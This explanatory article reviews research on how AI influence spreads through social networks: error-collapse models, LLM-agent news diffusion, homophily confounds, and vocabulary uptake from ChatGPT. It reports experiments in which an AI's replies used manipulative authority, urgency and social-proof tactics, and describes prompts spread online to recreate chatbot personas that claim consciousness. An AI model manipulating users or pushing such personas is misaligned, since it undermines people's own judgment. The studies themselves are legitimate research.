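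*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) examines when such errors fade and when they grow. It represents each person's beliefs as a set of probabilities and measures how far these are from the truth using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two match. In each round, people get part of their information from AI and the rest from each other, then correct some errors by checking.

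With a million people and one AI, there would be a million and one errors to follow. Bos and Bosi reduce these to two numbers, society's average error e and the AI's error q. They can do this because people keep averaging what they hear, so the differences between them fade compared with the average, and because the AI retrains on the average rather than on any one person's views. In the long run, each round then follows two equations:

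next e = m × e + b × q

next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

The number γ (gamma) is the share of the AI's old error that carries over when it retrains. The other two numbers measure how much error people receive from each other and from the AI:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

- μ (mu) is the share of information that comes from AI.
- δ (delta) is the share of errors that checking removes.
- α (alpha) is how much people and platforms magnify an error as they pass it on. A value of 1.2 makes it a fifth larger.
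- κ (kappa) is the share of the AI's error that a company or regulator filters out before it reaches people.

Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose both errors start at 1. After one round, society's error is m + b, while the AI's is still 1. If m + b is 0.9, society's error has fallen, and the AI's falls too when it retrains on what society says. If m + b is 1.1, both errors rise instead. The condition doesn't contain γ, so retraining more heavily on what society says changes how fast errors grow or fade, but not whether they grow.

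In an invented example, half of all information comes from AI, people magnify errors by a fifth, nobody filters out the AI's error and γ is 0.5. If checking removes 20% of errors, m + b is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, and society's error falls to about a quarter of its starting size after 20 rounds. If checking removes only 5%, the sum is 0.57 + 0.475 = 1.045, and the error is 63% larger after 20 rounds and still growing. Filtering out a tenth of the AI's error would bring the sum back to just below 1.

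### Does more AI use make collapse more likely?

Bos and Bosi conclude that the more a society relies on AI, the more filtering it needs. Their equations give this less support than it seems. Without a filter, the sum is:

m + b = (1 − μ) × (1 − δ)α + μ × (1 − δ)

This sum is a weighted average of (1 − δ)α, which determines whether errors would grow in a society without AI, and 1 − δ, which is always below 1. If errors die out without AI, they therefore die out at every level of AI use, and the filter isn't needed. If errors would grow without AI, more AI use makes the sum smaller, because α magnifies what people tell each other but not what the AI tells them. With α at 1.5 and checking at 20%, for example, the sum is 1.2 when nobody uses AI and 0.9 when AI supplies three quarters of all information.

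AI use can still cause a collapse in this model if it makes people check less. Bos and Bosi later let people choose how much effort to put into checking. They assume that checking pays off less when AI content is more common or less accurate. Heavier AI use therefore lowers δ, as in the example where it fell from 20% to 5%. But people who know that an AI is unreliable might check its claims more carefully, which would make the system more stable.

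People's beliefs can still be inaccurate even if society avoids collapse. If the AI makes the same error every round instead of learning from society, society's average error settles at bq/(1 − m). In the example with 20% checking, that is 77% of the AI's error. Errors last longer in societies divided into groups that mostly listen to their own members, but the condition for collapse stays the same.

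Bos and Bosi describe their equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, and in a collapse beliefs move far from it. The model can therefore indicate when small errors start to grow, but not how far from the truth beliefs would end up. It also contains no data, so nobody knows whether small errors would grow in a real society.

### Fitting a model to simulated people

Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) used data from simulated people in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*. They ran 128 agents on GPT-3.5 and connected each to five others. They instructed each agent to be high or low on each of five personality traits, including openness and extraversion, which gives 32 possible personalities. One agent shared a report of a protest or an attack in the Philippines with its neighbours, and the agents who received it decided whether to share it too. The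 researchers ran 15 rounds for each of ten reports and repeated the whole experiment five times.

The share of agents who had passed on the news rose in an S-shaped curve. Tian and colleagues fitted this curve with an infection model without recovery, in which agents belong to one of two groups. The share U of agents in a group who have yet to pass on the news changes at this rate:

dU/dt = −kτUE

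Here k is the number of neighbours, E is the share of all agents who have passed on the news, and τ (tau) is the transmission rate for each tie. The best-fitting rates were 0.285 for the eager group and 0.013 for the reluctant group. When half of all agents have shared the news, an eager agent has about a 50% chance of sharing it within the next round, compared with 3% for a reluctant agent.

The two-rate model's curve typically differed from the simulated one by 2.2 percentage points. A model with 33 parameters, which predicted individual decisions from personality and the type of news, was off by 4.1 points. The two-rate model did better partly because the researchers had chosen its rates to match the overall curve as closely as possible.

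The good fit shows that two numbers can summarise a complicated simulation. That could help someone forecast how news spreads among similar bots, or use little computing power to compare ways to slow it down. When a population is mixed, a forecaster could mistake a slowdown for the end of the spread. The curve levelled off when 80% to 90% of agents had shared the news, but in the fitted model, most of the eager group had finished by then and the reluctant group was still slowly catching up.

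The fit can't show that news spreads like an infection among people, partly because the researchers built that pattern, known as simple contagion, into the simulation. In each round, the software asked an agent once for every neighbour who had shared the news, so an agent with three such neighbours had three chances to say yes. If people instead wait until several friends have shared something, the simulation couldn't have shown it.

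The division into two groups also depends on the agents' instructions. In a separate test, agents with some personalities shared news 5% of the time and the others shared it 82% of the time. Openness affected sharing most. But people's openness varies by degree, not just between high and low, and nobody compared the agents' decisions with those of people who have the same traits.

Language-model agents are the right subjects for a study of how bots spread news, but they need to be checked against people before they are used as stand-ins for them. The work of Hitz and colleagues gives a reason for caution, because agents that follow their friends more readily than people do would make contagion among people look stronger than it is. Tian and colleagues suggest experiments with human participants as a next step.

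### AI companions in place of human influence

An AI can also affect how behaviour spreads by taking the place of a person. A smaller share of the social influence on people then comes from other humans, including friends of friends, and a larger share comes from AI. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this "reduced human social influence" and argues that it could slow changes in social norms and make central control easier.

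The paper has no equations, but a threshold example shows how both effects could occur. Suppose a man would take six months of parental leave if three of his ten confidants approved. AI companions then replace four of the ten, and all four favour the traditional few weeks. He still needs three approvals, but only six people remain, so the share of them who must approve rises from 30% to half and he takes longer to adopt the new norm.

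If the company then updates its companions to favour long leave, four of his ten confidants change their view overnight. He takes the leave even though no person he knows has changed their mind. The company could just as easily have turned him against long leave, and it could influence millions of other users in the same way on the same day.

If he keeps all ten human confidants and adds four companions, the result depends on whether his threshold is a share or a number. If it is a share, he needs 30% of 14, which is five people instead of three. If it is a number, he still needs three, and the companions don't slow the spread.

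Knox and colleagues call their causal claims speculative and present them as hypotheses to test. Their most doubtful assumption is that an AI companion is equal to a friend. A man who cares what his colleagues think of him may not care how a chatbot responds to him. The argument also assumes that AI accounts for a substantial share of the influence on people. In the French trial of daily AI conversations, participants saw less of their friends and family, but the effect may have been very small.

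### Could AI calm contagion or add new views?

AI agents that never change their behaviour can slow the spread of a good norm, but they can also stop a harmful habit. In the earlier circle of ten, where people take up a behaviour only once two of their contacts have, if persons 1 and 2 start sharing a cruel rumour, it reaches everyone. If AI agents that never share it replace persons 4 and 9, the rumour spreads to persons 3 and 10 and stops there, because nobody else ever has two contacts who share it.

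Records from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggest that agents can calm an exchange. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* analyses almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from the site. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of those replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from day to day. This doesn't show that agents would calm people, because an angry person who gets a neutral reply from a bot may feel ignored and complain more loudly.

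More AI agents don't always have a larger effect either. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models agents placed at random in a social network whose members play games that set self-interest against the common good. Cooperation was highest when agents made up an intermediate share of the network. Hitz and colleagues found a steady increase instead, but in their threshold simulations people never reverse a decision, so another agent that adopts easily can only help the spread. In the games, people can start cooperating and later stop.

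AI could also bring new views into a close-knit group. If everyone a teenager knows thinks that therapy is for weak people, she may first hear a different view from a chatbot. But if teenagers everywhere get the same answer from the same assistant, each group hears something new while the groups become more alike. The variety AI adds across a society therefore depends on how much answers differ between assistants and between users.

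## Is there evidence that AI's influence spreads between people?

In models of contagion, people pass on what they pick up from an AI. To test this assumption, researchers have to show that someone changed because a friend had changed, rather than because the two use the same assistant or were alike to begin with.

### Why similar friends prove little

Friends may act alike without influencing each other, for example because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a parent's question to a boy called Ian: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that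 is falling down. Holding Joey back would stop Ian only in the first case.

Checking who changed first doesn't show whether one friend influenced the other. Suppose thrill-seekers befriend each other and also tend to try AI companions. If Joey downloads one in March, he is probably a thrill-seeker, so his friend Ian probably is too, and Ian may well download one by May even if they never discuss it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when researchers haven't measured such a trait, they can't separate homophily from influence without strong assumptions.

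Some researchers had hoped to get around this by studying one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a shared cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, people still seemed to be more influenced by the friends they named than by the people who named them, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

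Studies can greatly overestimate influence if they don't account for homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) tracked 276,431 academics on Twitter, 18% of whom opened an account on the rival network Bluesky. Those who followed people who had just joined Bluesky were much more likely to join themselves. The researchers compared them with similar academics who followed no one who had just joined, and found that homophily accounted for 62% of the apparent influence when one person they followed had joined, and up to 93% when three or more had.

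Some real influence remained. In August 2024 a Brazilian court suspended Twitter in Brazil, which pushed Brazilians towards Bluesky, while users abroad could stay on Twitter. Academics in other countries who followed several Brazilians then became more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none. Like the rain in the Facebook study, the ban directly affected some people but not their friends elsewhere.

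Friends often use the same AI assistant, as well as having similar temperaments. The assistant can make them behave alike even if they don't influence each other, which makes it even harder to tell whether AI's influence spreads between people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this kind of problem environmental confounding.

### A trial that could detect transmission

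Health education researchers already use a suitable design, the egocentric network-based randomised trial. As *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains, each participant names some friends or other contacts. The researchers randomly choose which participants to treat, and never treat the contacts. They can survey everyone before and after, as in *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference* (2023).

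An experiment could randomly assign half its participants to take their quarrels to an AI assistant for a month, while the other half don't, and then compare the two groups' contacts. If the AI users' contacts became less willing to apologise, homophily (people's tendency to befriend others like themselves) couldn't explain the difference, because both groups started with similar friends. The researchers would also have to check whether the contacts had started using the assistant themselves. A woman might sulk more because she is copying her brother, or because he led her to download the app and the app changed her.

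Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the AI shifts its users by 0.2 standard deviations and a quarter of that shift, 0.05, reaches each contact. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in contacts, the researchers would need about 6,300 contacts in each group, and more if one person's contacts resemble each other. They would also have to survey the contacts' own friends to find out whether the influence spreads beyond the users' contacts.

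*AI Adoption Spillovers* (Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that similarly uses random seating, to test whether students take up AI more often when they sit behind classmates who use it. Random seating prevents friends with similar habits from choosing to sit together. The experiment tests only whether AI use spreads, and the effects of that use might not spread with it.

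### A study that claims to have measured it

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that AI manipulation passes between people. In the study, 120 participants each completed 12 tasks in which an AI advised them on a decision. Some replies were neutral. Others invoked experts, created urgency, claimed that most people agreed, or appealed to the common good, at low, medium or high intensity. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a vulnerability score from 0 to 1.

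Participants then read and commented on anonymous excerpts in which earlier participants explained their decisions. The researchers measured the effects immediately, after 24 hours and after a week.

| Kind of reply | Vulnerability | Recovery rate | Persistence after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Social proof | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
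| Common good | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

To measure influence between participants, Asif and colleagues fitted a neural network to the record of who had read whose excerpts. The network gave an average "cross-influence coefficient" of 0.37, also on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that social connections amplified the spread of manipulation by 23% and conclude that the effects of manipulation can spread through social interaction.

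#### Nobody was untreated

The design can't support that conclusion, because everyone in the sample, including the people who read the excerpts, had received manipulative replies from the AI. If a reader and a writer both trusted the AI too much, the AI could have caused this in each of them separately.

Participants also had little contact with each other. Asif and colleagues write in an appendix that they used the excerpts to "simulate" discussions, so nobody could question the writer or talk the decision over. Reading someone's reasons can still influence a person. A better test would recruit people who had never seen the AI's replies and randomly assign them excerpts from writers who had received either manipulative or neutral advice.

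#### What the 0.37 measures

The coefficient comes from attention weights, which set how much each writer counts when the neural network predicts a reader's behaviour. In standard networks of this type, each reader's weights add up to 1, so someone who read three excerpts would have an average weight of a third even if none of them had any effect.

The effect depends on another part of the equation, a matrix that multiplies the writers' behaviour and could be close to zero whatever the weights are. The researchers don't report checking for this, which they could do by shuffling the record of who read whom and fitting the network again. If the coefficient stayed near 0.37, it wouldn't be measuring influence.

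The 23% figure has a similar weakness. It also comes from the attention weights, and the protocol includes no group randomly assigned to work without excerpts.

#### An epidemic model that loses people

To describe how the effects lasted, Asif and colleagues used a variant of the SIR model, with people divided into susceptible, influenced and recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI + μR

dI/dt = βSI − (α + ν)I

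dR/dt = αI − μR

Here β (beta) is the transmission rate, α (alpha) the recovery rate and μ (mu) the rate at which recovered people become susceptible again. The paper describes ν (nu) as the effect of repeated exposure.

Everyone should always be in one of the three groups, so the three changes should add up to zero, but they add up to −νI. In a model of a deadly disease, that term would represent deaths. If 40 of the 120 participants are influenced and ν is 0.05 per day, two people a day leave the influenced group without joining another.

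The ν term also works in the wrong direction. People stay influenced for an average of 1/(α + ν) days, so a higher ν shortens the influence. With α at 0.20 per day, adding a ν of 0.05 cuts the average from five days to four. But in the study's data, people who had at least three manipulative interactions recovered 28% more slowly. To match that, repeated exposure should lower α.

Three measurements are also too few to estimate four unknown rates reliably. If half the participants are still influenced after a week, people may be recovering slowly, or recovering quickly and then relapsing. Asif and colleagues don't report the rates they fitted, so readers can't tell which of these the model implies.

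The one-week results are hard to interpret even without the model. Neutral replies had a persistence score of 0.32, so only the difference between that and the other scores could reflect manipulation. Each participant also saw several kinds of reply, so a general change in trust a week later could have come from any of them.

#### Numbers that don't agree

The paper reports conflicting correlations between the intensity of manipulation and the vulnerability score, 0.71 in one part and 0.90 in another. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, which might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say so.

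The main test of whether the kinds of reply differed has a similar problem. The paper reports an F statistic of 28.41 with 4 and 476 degrees of freedom, and an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41. These figures determine the effect size:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) = 0.19

An effect of 0.19 would still be substantial. The study provides some evidence that manipulative wording makes people more likely to follow an AI's advice, but no evidence that they pass the effect on to other people.

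### A strategy that outlasted the machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of transmission. In its puzzle, 1,155 people made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. Most people avoided losses and took the 200-point links they could see. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points at the start, which led to a series of 400-point links.

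The researchers arranged the players in 30 chains of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half the chains, the first generation included three machine players that had learned the best strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's recorded moves, and then solved new puzzles alone.

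From the third generation on, participants could watch only people. In nine of the 15 chains that had started with machines, at least one person in every later generation still used the machines' strategy. The strategy died out in the other six. In the chains without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

This is transmission from person to person, and random assignment rules out homophily. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Players could see who was scoring well, and 87% chose the best scorer available. They earned more money if they did well and had to copy the moves they watched. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated strategies that were harder to learn, or scores that were harder to compare, the strategies failed to spread.

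Most of the effects that worry people about AI have no visible score. A woman can't see, for example, whether refusing to apologise benefits her brother. A habit with obvious benefits could spread more easily, even if it harms other people. Colleagues can quickly see that someone saves an hour a day by letting AI write their messages, but not that the recipients feel less valued.

The machines were also small game-playing programs rather than chatbots, and they taught by example. The experiment shows that people can preserve an AI's discovery after the AI is gone, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

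### Bots placed among people

An older experiment showed that bots can affect people they have no direct contact with. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis had groups of 20 play a game in which each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Some groups included three simple bots. Groups often got stuck when every player was waiting for someone else to move. Bots that had many neighbours and occasionally chose a colour at random cut the typical time to a solution by more than half, and also changed how the humans played with each other.

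That is indirect influence, but not quite contagion. When a player changed from green to orange, the neighbours had to adjust to avoid a clash, so the effect spread without anyone adopting the bot's behaviour. It also lasted only as long as the game.

Researchers have since looked for such effects on real websites. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to have human and bot accounts give comments, awards or donations on Reddit, Wikipedia and DonorsChoose, a site where people fund classroom projects. Only the Reddit results seem to be public so far.

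In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users. They randomly assigned each one to receive either no award or a symbolic award worth a dollar, given by an account that looked human or one that introduced itself as a bot. The message with the award praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

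The awards didn't make people more active over the next 12 hours. Users who won a bot's lottery wrote less than those who received nothing, but the researchers didn't correct this result for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance. To look for spillover, they counted other people's votes and replies on what the users wrote next. Awards from bots had no significant effect on these. Users whom a "human" had praised for moral integrity received more votes, but that result disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons.

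The experiment therefore shows neither contagion nor a common source. But activity on Reddit varies so much from hour to hour that the experiment could have missed small effects. A one-line message from a bot is also a much weaker influence than a month of conversation with an assistant. Posts from covert operations that used ChatGPT haven't spread far beyond the accounts that published them.

### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

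Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", which researchers can trace. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI were becoming more common in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences. But the speakers may have been reading from notes that ChatGPT helped write.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided much of this problem by using 737,083 hours of podcasts that software had classified as unscripted conversation. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected 13 to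 18 months after the release. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, though the education result could be due to chance. Sports podcasts showed no increase.

An experiment with 496 people confirmed that a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's word choice.

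Both results show influence passing from AI to people, but neither shows it then passing from one person to another. A podcast host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, an article that ChatGPT helped to write, or a guest. Many people picking up the word from the same source is enough to explain the rise. Yakura and colleagues did simulate spread between people, in a model where one source has many connections, but a simulation can't show that the spread happened.

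The later fall in "delve" is harder to explain that way. If people used the word only because ChatGPT did, its use should have returned to the old level once newer models dropped it. Instead, it fell 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. People may have avoided the word after hearing that it made them sound like an AI, which would be a social effect. But newer models use "delve" less than people did, so a common source could also have lowered its use below the old level. "Boast" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected.

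The picture game could test for the missing step. After learning "mug" from the chatbot, each participant would play with a person who had never used the chatbot, and that person would then describe new pictures alone. If these partners used "mug" more often than the partners of people who had learned "cup", the word would have spread beyond the chatbot's users.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI on the team affected teammates' shared language, what they paid attention to and how close they felt. If everyone on a team heard the AI, however, it could have influenced each of them directly. To show that its influence spreads between people, researchers would need to have one member use the AI privately and then find its words or ideas in the others.

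### Prompts that recreate an AI persona

Some online communities spread AI influence deliberately. In 2025, people who believed that their chatbot had developed its own personality began posting prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez collected examples in the essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Many of the personas claimed to be conscious and talked about spirals and awakening.

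When someone copies such a prompt from a forum, the text spreads from one person to another, but it is less clear whether the beliefs and attachments spread with it. People who visit these forums may already think that their chatbot is conscious (homophily), and the personas may resemble each other because the same model produced them (a common source). Lopez's examples show that people share the prompts, but not how many others try them or change their minds as a result.

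Researchers could check whether a persona spreads between people by looking for details that come from only one prompt, such as an invented name. If that name appeared in the chats of people who had read the prompt, the researchers would know that the persona had spread. To find out whether the persona changed anyone's beliefs, they would also need to know what those people thought of their chatbots before reading the prompt.
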